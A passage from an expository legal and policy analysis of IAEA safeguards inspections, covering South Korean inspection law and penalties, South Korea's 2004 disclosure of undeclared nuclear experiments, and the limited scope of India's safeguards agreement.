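Between those two dates, the National Assembly amended the older Atomic Energy Act. In an English text of that Act in FAOLEX, the legal database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Article 103(4) is nearly identical to today's Article 98(4) and also refers to people engaged in research. The text marks this paragraph and the one on seals as amended by Act No. 6354 of 16 January 2001. The timing suggests that the legislature was preparing for the protocol, which also covers such research. But the amendment came three years before the protocol took effect, so the lack of a power of entry can't explain the whole delay.

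In December 2005, the year after South Korea disclosed undeclared nuclear experiments, the legislature amended the law again to require training in nuclear control for some researchers and operators' staff. The inspection provisions moved to the Nuclear Safety Act in 2011. The NSSC now has the role that the old Act gave to a minister, and the list of places the IAEA may enter now includes ships.

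### Penalties and secrets

Anyone who refuses, obstructs or evades an IAEA inspection, or makes a false statement in one, faces up to a year's imprisonment with labour, a fine of up to 10 million won, or both. Article 117(3) sets the same penalty for turning away the NSSC. In Japan, refusing the IAEA carries only a fine of roughly the same value. A South Korean company can also be fined up to 10 million won under Article 120 if an employee commits the offence, unless it took proper care to prevent it. A manager who refuses inspectors entry therefore has more to lose than a large company does.

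The Act gives nobody the power to enter by force, and a general law on administrative investigations adds procedural rules. The NSSC also seems to have less leverage through licences than its Japanese counterpart, which can attach licence conditions to implement international agreements. Article 99 allows the NSSC to attach only conditions "necessary to secure safety", which probably would not cover a duty to admit safeguards inspectors.

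Seals are a weak point in the Act because it contains no specific penalty for refusing or breaking one. Article 98(5) lets the IAEA attach seals and install monitoring equipment, but Article 117(3) penalises only refusals under Article 98(2) and (4). To enforce a seal, the NSSC would have to inspect the premises itself, find a violation of the Act or of an international commitment, and order the occupier to correct it. Disobeying that order is an offence with the same maximum penalty as those refusals.

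Hyung (2020), in *Review on the adequacy of the penalty regulations related to nuclear inspections*, questions whether lying to inspectors should be a crime. The constitution protects people from being forced to testify against themselves in criminal cases, and South Korea normally punishes lying as perjury only when the speaker is under oath. Someone who lies to a tax official faces an administrative fine, and Hyung would treat nuclear inspections the same way. The constitutional argument seems stronger for silence than for lies. An engineer who declines to answer an IAEA inspector might be "refusing" the inspection under Article 117(3), and a court would have to decide whether the engineer could stay silent to avoid self-incrimination.

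The penalties for leaking secrets are much harsher than those for refusing inspectors. Under Articles 108 and 115, an official who discloses confidential information on nuclear energy faces up to ten years' imprisonment. KINAC's staff probably face the same penalty, because Article 121 treats them as public officials under the penal provisions when they carry out work for the NSSC. Officials may use the information only to enforce the Act, which gives a company some protection against its files reaching a prosecutor in an unrelated case. Articles 108 and 115 do not bind the IAEA's own inspectors.

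### Declarations from laboratories and companies

Article 98(1) lets the NSSC order reports and documents, and the NSSC uses this power to collect the information for South Korea's declarations. The Enforcement Decree, which the NSSC publishes in English with amendments up to March 2017, extends the reporting duty beyond licensed operators. Article 138 of the Decree covers people who handle controlled materials specified by the NSSC, and people who do research and development on fuel-cycle processes or systems it has specified. The NSSC's authority therefore extends to university laboratories with no nuclear material. Failing to report, or reporting falsely, is punishable by up to a year in prison.

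The leaders of such research projects must also attend training in nuclear control, which the NSSC can delegate to KINAC. Under the 2020 text, an institution that fails to send them can face an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, three times the maximum for turning away an IAEA inspector.

Many of the smaller holders are not in the nuclear business. Older KINAC slides list radiation shielding as one use of nuclear material in other industries. *Endeavors for Resilience in Safeguards Implementation in 2020* (Lim, 2021) counts 268 companies with small quantities of nuclear material, which together held 53 tonnes of depleted uranium. KINAC inspected eight small holders in 2020. At that rate, a company could expect a national inspection about once in 33 years, although 2020 was a pandemic year and probably not typical.

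KINAC can check the others from their paperwork. According to 이 (2026), a 2025 NSSC notice includes information analysis in the scope of a national inspection. KINAC verifies what a holder has declared, examines how it keeps its accounts, and looks into unaccounted-for material and differences between what one site shipped and another received.

### KINAC inspectors and NSSC officials

Article 98(4) requires supervision by "public officials belonging to and designated by" the NSSC. KINAC's inspectors are not civil servants, but they usually work beside the IAEA. Under the Decree, the NSSC delegates to KINAC the tasks of inspecting operators' accounts and providing "personnel and technical support" for inspections under Article 98(2) and (4).

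In the 2019 presentation, Hyung argued that this delegation leaves KINAC with little legal power. Provisions such as Article 16 require a reactor operator to undergo an accounting inspection, which KINAC may carry out. But the powers to enter, question and take samples come from Article 98, which limits people's rights, and South Korea's rules on outsourcing government work do not allow private bodies to exercise such powers. KINAC should therefore not impose burdens on operators in its own inspections, even under Article 98.

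If Hyung is right, an IAEA inspector has stronger statutory powers in a South Korean plant than the accompanying KINAC inspector. An occupier charged with refusing the IAEA might also argue in court that the inspectors had no right to enter because no NSSC official was present. Licensed operators have little reason to try this, since they depend on the NSSC for their business, but a small company might.

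### Unannounced inspections

*Implementation of IAEA's Unannounced Inspection at LWR in the ROK* (Lee, 2019) describes how South Korea and the IAEA introduced unannounced routine inspections at light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. They held seven rehearsals in the summer of 2014 to test how quickly inspectors could reach nuclear material. The government knew about the first four in advance but the operators did not, and neither knew about the last three. South Korea and the IAEA then agreed that inspectors should start work within two hours of arriving at the security gate.

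Six demonstration inspections followed. The IAEA met the deadline every time, but KINAC's inspectors often arrived later.

| Demonstration | IAEA inspector at the measuring point | KINAC inspector at the measuring point | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2015 | 1 h 42 min | 6 h 10 min | 4 h 28 min |
| 23 July 2015 | 1 h 47 min | 4 h 20 min | 2 h 33 min |
| 26 November 2015 | 1 h 48 min | 2 h 13 min | 25 min |
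| 9 December 2015 | 1 h 53 min | 1 h 53 min | None |
| 25 January 2016 | 1 h 40 min | 1 h 40 min | None |
| 26 January 2016 | 1 h 58 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 1 min |

The delays matter because, under the agreed procedure, the IAEA inspector waits at the measuring point for the KINAC inspector before verifying anything. South Korea dealt with the problem by stationing KINAC inspectors near each light-water reactor site.

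Unannounced inspections began in earnest in May 2016. Lee timed twelve of them, and inspectors took an average of 1 hour 41 minutes to reach the measuring point. The last stage, from the operator's office to the fuel, was the slowest at 44 minutes, mainly because the operators' own procedures for IAEA visits were unclear. Inspectors had a right of entry but still had to get through radiation checks and paperwork. Shin (2021), in *Unannounced Safeguards Inspection and its Efficiency Assessment*, notes that operators had to rewrite their site-entry rules, and asks whether the looser rules weakened security.

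The IAEA had hoped to save effort because South Korea was the fifth most expensive country for it to inspect in 2014. But Shin found that the average time it spent at light-water reactors rose from 49 to 53 inspector-days a year. In 2020 it carried out 95 inspections in South Korea and nine complementary access visits, five of them at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, the main state laboratory. They took 289 inspector-days, according to Lim. The pandemic quarantine of 14 days for travellers could have stopped short-notice visits, but the foreign ministry and the IAEA agreed on a visa that exempted inspectors who tested negative.

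### The proposed Basic Law

South Korea may soon have more sensitive plants to inspect. It has no enrichment or reprocessing plants, but in November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to both for civilian purposes. Jun (2026), in *Why South Korea Needs a Basic Law on the Peaceful Use*, argues that the country should first pass a Basic Law on the Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy. Jun, a former presidential secretary who heads the Korea Nuclear Policy Society, points out that North Korea's arsenal is growing and that many South Koreans want nuclear weapons, so other countries will suspect that enrichment has a military purpose. Existing laws promote nuclear energy and regulate its safety, but in Jun's view they do not clearly enough set out the principles of peaceful use and non-proliferation. A law would be a stronger commitment than a president's promise, and violators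 would face legal sanctions.

Jun also reports the objection that the law is unnecessary because South Korea already meets its obligations. The objection has some force for inspectors, because a declaration of peaceful purpose would not bring any more buildings under Article 98(4), and a later National Assembly could repeal it. The law would do more if it made it a crime for a company or an official to divert material. It could also give the IAEA access to the premises that Article 98(4) does not seem to cover, though Jun does not propose this.

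The law would have a larger, indirect effect if it helped South Korea win acceptance for a reprocessing plant, because inspectors would then have far more to do. The annual ceiling for one large plutonium plant is at least 450 inspector-days, well above what the IAEA used in the whole country in 2020. If the plans for enrichment and reprocessing fail, inspections will continue much as they do now, with or without a Basic Law.

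### Fuel for nuclear-powered submarines

The South Korean government also wants nuclear-powered submarines, to strengthen its non-nuclear deterrent against North Korea. A comprehensive safeguards agreement does not forbid them. *Recommendations for South Korea's Nuclear Energy Use* (Shim, 2025) describes their propulsion as a "non-proscribed military activity", for which a state may temporarily take nuclear material out of safeguards.

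Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's 1972 model safeguards agreement, a state that wants to exclude nuclear material from safeguards for a military activity must tell the IAEA about the activity and confirm that it will not use the material in weapons or break an earlier promise of peaceful use. The two then agree on when safeguards will stop and resume, and the state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the excluded material. The IAEA does not approve the military activity and has no right to classified information about it. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

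Supporters of the submarines can therefore argue that the treaty allows for them. The main worry is that nobody outside the navy could easily check that the fuel was still in the submarine. The Korea Times reported that the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said on a visit to Seoul in April 2026 that "technically sound agreements" with the agency were "indispensable" before the programme goes ahead. Grossi wants inspectors to be able to check that the material is used only to power the submarine.

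Shim favours the submarine programme but wants South Korea to keep it strictly separate from civilian nuclear work and start talks with the IAEA as soon as possible. If South Korea used American material or technology in submarine fuel without permission, US law would require an end to US nuclear exports to the country. Shim expects this would shut down all of South Korea's nuclear power plants, which rely on American or American-licensed fuel. According to Jun, the government has said that the United States will supply the submarine fuel. Jun's Basic Law would forbid using civilian enrichment plants to make it. This would simplify inspectors' work at an enrichment plant, because any transfer to the navy would be illegal. If South Korea made its own submarine fuel, inspectors would have to verify how much enriched uranium left the plant for a place they might not be able to enter.

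The arrangement with the IAEA would determine what inspectors could do at a shipyard or naval base. If the arrangement suspended all checks while the fuel was in military use, inspectors might measure the fuel beforehand and again when it came back years later, relying only on the state's reports in between. Article 98(4) would not need to be amended, because the right of entry extends only as far as South Korea's international commitments.

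If the arrangement did provide for visits, as Grossi seems to want, Article 98(4) might not be enough. It covers ships, but only those of people who handle internationally controlled materials, which the Act defines as materials under safeguards. Fuel that South Korea had taken out of safeguards would arguably no longer count. The National Assembly would then have to create a new power to enter the shipyard, or the government would have to rely on the navy and its contractors to let inspectors in.

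## South Korea's 2004 disclosure of undeclared nuclear experiments

On 23 August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without reporting it. By November it had also admitted separating plutonium in 1982, making uranium metal in the 1980s and trying another enrichment method from 1979. The amounts were tiny, but enriched uranium and plutonium can both fuel a nuclear weapon. South Korea had twice refused to let the IAEA visit the laser laboratory before its Additional Protocol gave inspectors wider legal rights, so the case is a good test of how much those rights help inspectors.

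The main source is *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (GOV/2004/84), a report to the IAEA's Board of Governors from Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General. It is dated 11 November 2004, and the Board lifted the restriction on it on 26 November.

### The experiments

Most of the work took place at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), the main state laboratory, which then had sites in Daejeon and Seoul.

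| Activity | When | Starting material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979 to 1981 | 700 g of natural uranium oxide | A very small quantity at 0.72% uranium-235 |
| Plutonium separation | Fuel irradiated July to December 1981, dissolved April to May 1982 | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the fuel, of which less than 40 mg reached the final solution, by South Korea's estimate |
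| Conversion to metal | 1980s | Less processed natural uranium | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal |
| Laser enrichment | January, February and May 2000 | 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal | About 200 mg, averaging 10.2% uranium-235 and reaching 77% |

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, so the chemical method achieved almost nothing. Bombs usually need uranium enriched to at least 80 to 90%, according to The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium*. The laser experiments came close to that at their peak, but the uranium they enriched contained only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235 in total. The plutonium in the irradiated fuel was less than a ten-thousandth of the amount needed for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA* (2004) gives 0.7 grams as the amount South Korea separated, but ElBaradei's report gives that figure for all the plutonium in the fuel.

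The laser work also began earlier than South Korea first admitted. In August it described three experiments from January and February 2000. By November the IAEA believed that KAERI had carried out at least ten related experiments since 1993, starting with a test of how uranium evaporates.

In the plutonium case, South Korea both omitted information and filed false reports. It correctly notified the IAEA when the fuel went to the Seoul reactor in July 1981. But its inventory of 31 May 1982 listed the fuel as still in the reactor core, although scientists had already dissolved it. In September 1983, South Korea wrote the fuel off as an unirradiated item.

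### The visits that South Korea refused

The IAEA first asked to visit KAERI's laser research centre in Daejeon on 10 December 2002, to confirm what the centre was doing. South Korea refused, and refused again when the IAEA repeated the request on 1 April 2003. According to Kerr's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*, a South Korean embassy official said the country did not have to allow the visits because it had not yet ratified the Additional Protocol.

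The official seems to have been right about the law. *The Text of the Agreement of 31 October 1975* (IAEA, 1976) limits routine inspectors to agreed strategic points, and South Korea had declared no nuclear work at the laser centre. A special inspection would also have needed South Korea's agreement, and a dispute could have gone to arbitration unless the Board considered the matter urgent. The IAEA instead requested both visits as a "transparency measure", which a state may decline.

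However, South Korea was relying on a gap in the IAEA's access that its own breach had created. If it had reported the uranium in the laser experiments, the centre would have been a declared facility, and the IAEA could have inspected it without the protocol. So little material would have allowed only one routine inspection a year, but that would have been enough to get inspectors into the building.

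Domestic law was probably not the obstacle. The old Atomic Energy Act already covered research premises, and the government could presumably have told a state laboratory to admit the inspectors even if no law required it.

Inspectors reached the laser centre in March 2004, within weeks of the protocol taking effect. South Korea still did not let them take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear material on walls and equipment. It insisted sampling had to wait until it had submitted its first declaration under the protocol, and it continued to deny that its laser enrichment research used any nuclear material.

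This objection to sampling was weaker than the earlier one, though still arguable. The protocol allows inspectors to take samples anywhere on a nuclear site. But many of its grounds for a visit concern doubts about what a state has declared, and South Korea had not yet declared anything. ElBaradei did not list any of the three refusals among South Korea's breaches.

### What inspectors found after August

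KAERI told the science ministry about the enrichment only in late June 2004, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. The government submitted its declaration and a summary of the laser experiments on 23 August, and IAEA inspectors began work in South Korea a week later. They returned in late September and again in early November.

To trace the uranium, the inspectors went beyond KAERI's laboratories to a chemical plant in Ulsan that had processed imported phosphate ore, the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul and a former coal mine at Goesan. They also visited companies that made laser components. The power of entry under South Korean law might not have covered some of these places, but this didn't matter in 2004 because the government was cooperating.

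Inspectors examined records and the dismantled equipment, and took measurements, photographs and samples. They interviewed several of the scientists and put seals on the main laser components and the nuclear material.

IAEA inspectors had arrived too late to check everything. South Korea said that it had dismantled its three uranium metal laboratories in 1994, so the IAEA could not confirm how much metal they had made. Inspectors verified 133 kilograms still in storage, and the IAEA was still studying the relatively high processing losses that South Korea had reported. South Korean officials said that no operating records or technical reports remained from the plutonium experiment. Samples of uranium that supposedly came from the Goesan mine showed that it was depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and does not occur in a mine.

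### Old duties and new ones

All the breaches that ElBaradei listed were of the 1975 agreement, not the protocol. South Korea had failed to report:

- the uranium it used in the laser and chemical enrichment experiments, and the products;
- the production, storage and use of natural uranium metal, with the resulting losses and waste;
- the dissolved reactor fuel and the solution of uranium and plutonium that came from it;
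- design information for the places where it did this work.

Under Article 63 of the agreement, a state must normally report a change in its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. South Korea should have reported the plutonium solution by the end of June 1982 and the first laser experiments by about the beginning of March 2000. It supplied the missing reports in 2004.

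South Korea did not have to report all its uranium in this way. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2004*, the full accounting rules apply only once material is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Before that, a state has to report only certain imports and exports. The uranium metal South Korea made from phosphate ore had clearly reached that stage, but in November 2004 the IAEA was still assessing whether the uranium had reached it before being turned into metal.

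The protocol's wider declarations also cover plans for the next ten years, and the location and use of certain material the IAEA has exempted from safeguards. A duty to declare such material would have been useful in the 1990s, when KAERI used exempted depleted uranium in its laser tests. The laser enrichment of uranium had ended in 2000, so the protocol's research declaration, which covers current work, did not require South Korea to disclose it. The older agreement had required a report all along. Under the protocol, the government had to give an official account of its laser programme, and inspectors gained more ways to check that account.

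### Did inspectors' new rights force the disclosure?

The Board thought the case demonstrated "the utility of the Additional Protocol". Kang, Hayes and three colleagues agreed, arguing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that environmental sampling and laboratory analysis had forced South Korea to disclose the enrichment (quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Hayes Says ROK Cover-Up Demonstrated Importance of Inspections*, 2004). A sceptic could reply that inspectors left the laser centre in March with nothing, and learned of the enrichment only because South Korea chose to tell them. Neither explanation fits all four activities, which came to light in different ways.

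The IAEA detected the plutonium experiment through sampling under the older agreement, before the protocol was in force. In November 1997 it found two particles containing plutonium in samples from shielded cells at the Seoul research reactor, which was already under safeguards. The technique was fairly new there, and the IAEA treated the result with caution. It raised the matter with South Korea in December 1999, but the government did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003. The IAEA asked for an explanation that December and received one on 31 March 2004, six weeks after the protocol took effect. The embassy official told Kerr that the government had no records of the experiment and that the relevant scientists had died or left the country.

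The uranium metal is better evidence for the value of access. South Korea left some of its conversion work out of the August declaration, and the omitted work emerged only when inspectors checked where the uranium for the laser experiments had come from. The chemical enrichment came to light without a visit, after the IAEA asked about it on the basis of public information and South Korea confirmed it on 21 October 2004.

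If KAERI had stayed silent about the laser enrichment, the government might have declared in August that the programme used no nuclear material, as it had told inspectors in March. But the government's reason for refusing samples would then no longer have applied. According to the Nautilus Institute, the contaminated equipment was still in storage at KAERI. Traces of plutonium had survived in the Seoul cells for 15 years, so KAERI had good reason to expect that the IAEA would find enriched uranium too.

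South Korea chose to report the laser work, probably because it expected inspectors to find out anyway. The timing fits, since KAERI had kept quiet for four years and told the ministry about two months before the declaration, but this isn't proof. The government might have come forward regardless once it knew. A government determined to hide the work could also have used the five months between the March visit and the August declaration to remove the equipment and clean the rooms. The risk of exposure under the protocol was probably effective partly because South Korea wanted to remain in good standing with the IAEA.

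### Who knew about the experiments

Cho Chang-bom, head of South Korea's delegation to the IAEA meeting, told reporters that a small group of scientists had acted "without the knowledge or authorization of the government", VOA reported. South Korea later told the IAEA that only KAERI's president had authorised the laser experiments, which involved about 14 of the institute's scientists. The Nautilus Institute suggests that KAERI thought it could conceal the work because it had enriched so little uranium.

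Others doubted this account. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the Arms Control Association that more senior officials had probably known, given the number of government scientists involved, the expensive equipment and earlier efforts to deceive the IAEA. In Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security infers from the near-bomb-grade enrichment that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons". South Korea had run a weapons programme from 1974 until late 1976, when it stopped under American pressure.

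KAERI's statements added to the suspicion. In September 2004 its president, Chang In-soon, told the *Washington Post* that none of the uranium was enriched much above the average, but the government told the IAEA that enrichment had peaked at 77%.

The evidence for a weapons programme in 2000 is still thin. The IAEA confirmed that the laser experiments were small and found no sign that they had continued. But small experiments can teach scientists a lot. In *Toward Greater Transparency in Non-Nuclear Policy*, a study for a South Korean government-funded institute, Cheon quotes Mark Gorwitz's warning that once scientists have mastered the physics, building a larger plant is a matter of engineering. Cheon rejects the idea that the government wanted a bomb. The known facts are consistent with scientific curiosity, but also with a wish among some officials or managers to keep open the option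 of building a bomb.

The government was responsible for the breach even if it knew nothing about the experiments, because the 1975 agreement puts the duty to report on the government itself. If a state laboratory could enrich uranium without the responsible ministry finding out, the national system of accounting for nuclear material had failed.

### The Board's response

The Board agreed with ElBaradei that the failure to report was "of serious concern". Its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, also noted in a published conclusion (IAEA, 2004) that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued. The Board welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and asked ElBaradei to report again "as appropriate". It did not refer the country to the UN Security Council, although many had expected that it might.

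The Board must report a state to the Security Council if it finds the state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, but it may choose whether to report a state whose material the IAEA cannot verify. ElBaradei's report and the Board's conclusion both described South Korea's conduct as a failure to report in accordance with its agreement, and neither used the word "non-compliance". The difference in substance is hard to see, but the wording let the Board avoid a mandatory referral.

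Critics saw favouritism, because the United States was then pressing the Board to refer Iran. Global Issues describes the outcome as effectively a "free pass", and reports that South Korean officials had pressed ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report to the Board. Any such pressure failed, since the report gives the 77% figure. North Korea said in September that it could not negotiate over its own weapons until the truth about the South's experiments was known.

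Iran's undeclared programme was much more extensive than South Korea's, and the IAEA described Iran as slow and reactive in providing information. South Korea gave inspectors timely access to people and places after August 2004. Before then, however, it had refused two visits and taken more than four years to acknowledge the plutonium experiment after the IAEA first raised it. The Board seems to have given more weight to the recent cooperation than to the earlier concealment. This gives other states a reason to come forward, but it also weakens the deterrent against hiding something.

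Cheon also complains about leaks. Part of South Korea's confidential report reached an American newsletter within days, and on 2 September the science ministry felt obliged to publish the main finding itself. Cheon blames loose control over IAEA staff, citing newspaper stories that relied on "IAEA sources". But the newspapers also relied on diplomats, who could equally have supplied some of the information.

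### Reforms in South Korea

On 18 September 2004 the government announced four principles. It said it would not develop or possess nuclear weapons, would be open about its nuclear work and cooperate fully with inspectors, would observe non-proliferation agreements, and would use the trust this earned to expand the peaceful use of nuclear energy. These were political commitments and gave inspectors no new powers.

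The institutional reform in October was more substantial. The science ministry's safeguards support body had been affiliated with KAERI, the laboratory where most of the undeclared work took place. To remove doubts about independence, the ministry replaced it with a separate National Nuclear Management and Control Agency. According to Cheon, the new agency's tasks included national inspections, support for IAEA inspections, analysis of information for the protocol, and compulsory training for nuclear scientists and workers. KINAC has this role today.

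The training requirement, which became law in December 2005, was a sensible response if the scientists had acted alone, because some may not have understood that even milligrams had to appear in the accounts. If senior officials knew, an independent control agency would help more than training. But neither reform closed the possible gap in inspectors' right under domestic law to enter places such as the laser component companies.

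### The IAEA's broader conclusion

The IAEA took almost four years to close the case. At the end of 2004, it was still verifying whether South Korea's declarations were correct and complete. In the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006* (2007), South Korea was among 43 states with an Additional Protocol for which the agency could vouch only for declared material. To reach a broader conclusion, the IAEA had to evaluate all its information about the country, carry out any necessary complementary access and resolve every outstanding question or inconsistency.

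In its statement for 2007, released in June 2008, the IAEA found no sign that South Korea had diverted declared material and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA South Korean Concerns Resolved*, 2008). It therefore drew the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. This conclusion followed years of inspections and interviews with researchers and officials, according to Na's *IAEA Confirms Korea Uses Atomic Energy Peacefully* (2008).

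The conclusion did not establish who in the government had known about the experiments or why KAERI had done them. The IAEA had said in its 2004 statement that its authority to check for weapons development, as distinct from nuclear material, was "very limited".

The conclusion also allowed the IAEA to introduce integrated safeguards in South Korea, which it did on 1 July 2008, according to *Research on the IAEA State-Level Safeguards Approach in KAERI*. Under this system, the IAEA reduces its inspections at declared sites because it is more confident that the state has no undeclared material elsewhere.

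## India: inspectors admitted only to listed facilities

India lets IAEA inspectors into the nuclear facilities it has listed, and into other places only while they hold material or equipment under safeguards. The rest of its nuclear industry, including everything connected with its weapons, is closed to them. The IAEA has no right to name a building for inspection in India, whereas Japanese law can admit inspectors to almost any building the IAEA names under the Additional Protocol.

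### Why India accepts only limited safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a nuclear explosive before 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons and accepting comprehensive safeguards. It has never joined, so it has no treaty duty to open all its nuclear material to inspection.

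India wanted foreign reactors and fuel, and the suppliers insisted on safeguards for what they sold. The five older agreements, from 1971 to 1994, came out of such sales and arrangements. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, went further and made comprehensive safeguards a condition of most sales.

Ramachandran wrote in the Indian journal *Strategic Analysis* that the group's guidelines treated India as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so an order for a single turnkey power station, or just for fuel, would bring a demand for safeguards on all of India's nuclear facilities. Ramachandran thought India could instead negotiate an INFCIRC/66-type agreement and an additional protocol without compromising its "strategic programmes", the usual Indian term for nuclear weapons work.

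In a joint statement with the United States in July 2005, India said it was willing to separate its civilian and military facilities and place the civilian ones under safeguards. In September 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their condition.

### The separation plan of 2006

The Indian government put its separation plan to Parliament in March 2006. It offered inspectors access, in phases up to 2014, to 14 of the 22 thermal power reactors that India was then running or building. (Thermal reactors are the ordinary kind, unlike fast breeders, which can make more plutonium than they consume.) The plan excluded the other eight, at Tarapur, Kaiga and the Madras plant, and the fast breeders at Kalpakkam.

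India decided whether to include a facility by considering whether safeguards there would harm national security. A plant could be left out even if it only supplied electricity to the grid, as some of the eight reactors outside the plan do. The label "civilian" therefore reflects a government decision more than a physical property of the plant. India promised to put all future civilian power reactors under safeguards but kept the sole right to decide which ones were civilian.

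### What the 2009 agreement covers

The plan was a policy, and inspectors needed a treaty. That treaty is the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), or INFCIRC/754, which the IAEA's Board approved in August 2008 and the two sides signed the following February. A paper that the Board received in July 2008 describes it as an "umbrella agreement". India can bring one facility after another under it without negotiating a new treaty each time. Haniffa (2008) published the paper in *Full Text of the India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* while the Indian government was still keeping the text confidential.

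Paragraph 11 defines what is under safeguards:

- any facility that India has entered in the Annex to the agreement;
- nuclear material, equipment, components and certain other goods from abroad, if an arrangement with the supplier requires safeguards on them;
- nuclear material that India produces, processes or uses in a listed facility or with those imports;
- material that India has placed under safeguards as a substitute for any of this;
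- any other facility or location, but only while it is holding or working with such items.

The last category can give inspectors access to facilities that are not listed in the Annex. If India sends imported uranium to an unlisted fuel plant, for example, paragraph 34 requires India to tell the IAEA beforehand, let the agency review the plant's design, and wait until the agency confirms that it has arranged safeguards. The plant is then open to inspection only while the uranium is there.

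Imports will soon matter more, because in July 2026 Australia and India settled the terms for long-term exports of Australian uranium to India, 12 years after signing the underlying agreement, according to Nuclear News' *Terms finalized for Australian uranium exports to India* (2026). Australia is selling the uranium for peaceful use under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors will be able to track both the uranium and the plutonium that reactors make from it through India's fuel cycle.

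Paragraph 12 limits the agreement to these items, so the IAEA has no authority over anything else. Paragraph 5 also forbids it to "hinder or otherwise interfere" with material and technology that India has developed independently for its own purposes. An undeclared laboratory breaches a comprehensive agreement, but in India it would break no safeguards rule, provided it used nothing already under safeguards. If an Indian institute had carried out South Korea's laser enrichment of 2000 with Indian uranium from outside the list, India would not have had to report it.

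India can also request exemptions from safeguards for small amounts of nuclear material. Paragraph 23 exempts up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total (the uranium counts at less than its full weight), 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and 20 tonnes each of thorium and the most heavily depleted uranium. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

### Putting a facility on the list and taking it off

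India adds a facility in two steps. Once it has decided that conditions suit it, it files a general declaration of its civilian facilities. Then, "on the basis of its sole determination", it notifies the IAEA that it is offering a particular facility. The facility comes under safeguards on the day the IAEA receives the notification. Within four weeks India must normally supply a list of all the nuclear material there and, where a supplier's terms require it, details of imported equipment. Neither the IAEA's Board nor any supplier can add a facility on India's behalf. The only qualification is that India and the IAEA must first agree on procedures for enrichment plants.

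If a facility is already under one of the older agreements, India can move it to the newer one. The parties to the older agreement may then suspend safeguards under it so that the facility is not subject to two sets of rules. India's promise not to use the items for military purposes continues throughout.

India cannot remove a facility from the list on its own. Under paragraph 32, safeguards on a listed facility end only after India and the IAEA "have jointly determined" that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. In practice, that means closing and dismantling it, or at least removing its essential equipment. The agreement also has no withdrawal clause, and it lasts until safeguards have ended on every item or both parties agree to terminate it.

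Nuclear material can leave safeguards more easily than buildings can. Safeguards on material end if India returns it to the supplier, or if the IAEA finds that it has been used up or diluted beyond recovery. With the IAEA's agreement, India may also swap it for unsafeguarded material of the same element with at least as much fissionable content and a similar or greater concentration. A swap therefore does not reduce the amount under safeguards, but it lets India choose which batch inspectors watch.

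The preamble complicates this by stating that India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies fail. Indian officials had wanted protection against a repeat of the 1970s, when suppliers cut India off after its nuclear test. The better reading is that the phrase does not allow India to remove a reactor from safeguards and run it on unsafeguarded fuel. A preamble helps to interpret a treaty but does not usually override its operative clauses, and paragraph 32 contains no exception for fuel shortages. The closest operative clause, paragraph 52(c), only requires India to report without delay if a breach of a supply arrangement disrupts a listed facility.

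India could argue that a supplier's serious breach releases it from its duty to keep the reactor under safeguards, citing paragraph 10, which preserves its other rights under international law. But the supplier would be a third country, and India owes that duty to the IAEA, which would not have breached any obligation. More plausible corrective measures are buying fuel elsewhere, drawing on the fuel reserve that the preamble also mentions, or using Indian uranium while the reactor stays under safeguards.

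### The list since 2009

The Annex was blank when India signed. The IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a running index of the documents under the agreement, records the additions since then. The IAEA published the first in November 2009, six months after the agreement took effect, and four more by March 2014, the year the separation plan was due to finish. It published another six between February 2015 and January 2023. It also published a correction in 2015 and an amendment in January 2020 to an earlier entry.

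India kept adding facilities to the umbrella agreement after the plan's deadline, as its promise about future civilian reactors would require, but as of September 2025 the latest addition was from January 2023. Little can be concluded from that gap alone, because India doesn't have to notify anything until a new civilian plant is approaching operation or an import requires it.

### What inspectors may do at a listed facility

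Inspectors have the usual powers to audit, measure and sample at any facility on the list. The number of routine inspections depends on the facility's nuclear material, measured in effective kilograms, a unit that counts plutonium at its full weight. For a reactor, the IAEA uses the largest of these amounts: the material in it, the material passing through it in a year, and the plutonium or similar material it could make in a year.

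| Effective kilograms | Maximum routine inspections a year |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | None |
| More than 1, up to 5 | 1 |
| More than 5, up to 10 | 2 |
| Each further band of 5, up to 60 | 1 more per band, to a maximum of 12 |
| More than 60 | Access at all times |

An ordinary power reactor can make well over 60 kilograms of plutonium in a year, enough that inspectors may enter most listed power reactors at any time. The IAEA need not give notice when effective safeguards require a surprise visit. In Japan and South Korea, routine reactor inspections are limited to agreed strategic points and a maximum number of inspector-days. On paper, the IAEA therefore has wider routine access inside a listed Indian reactor than inside a Japanese one, although it must agree with India on how surprise visits work in practice.

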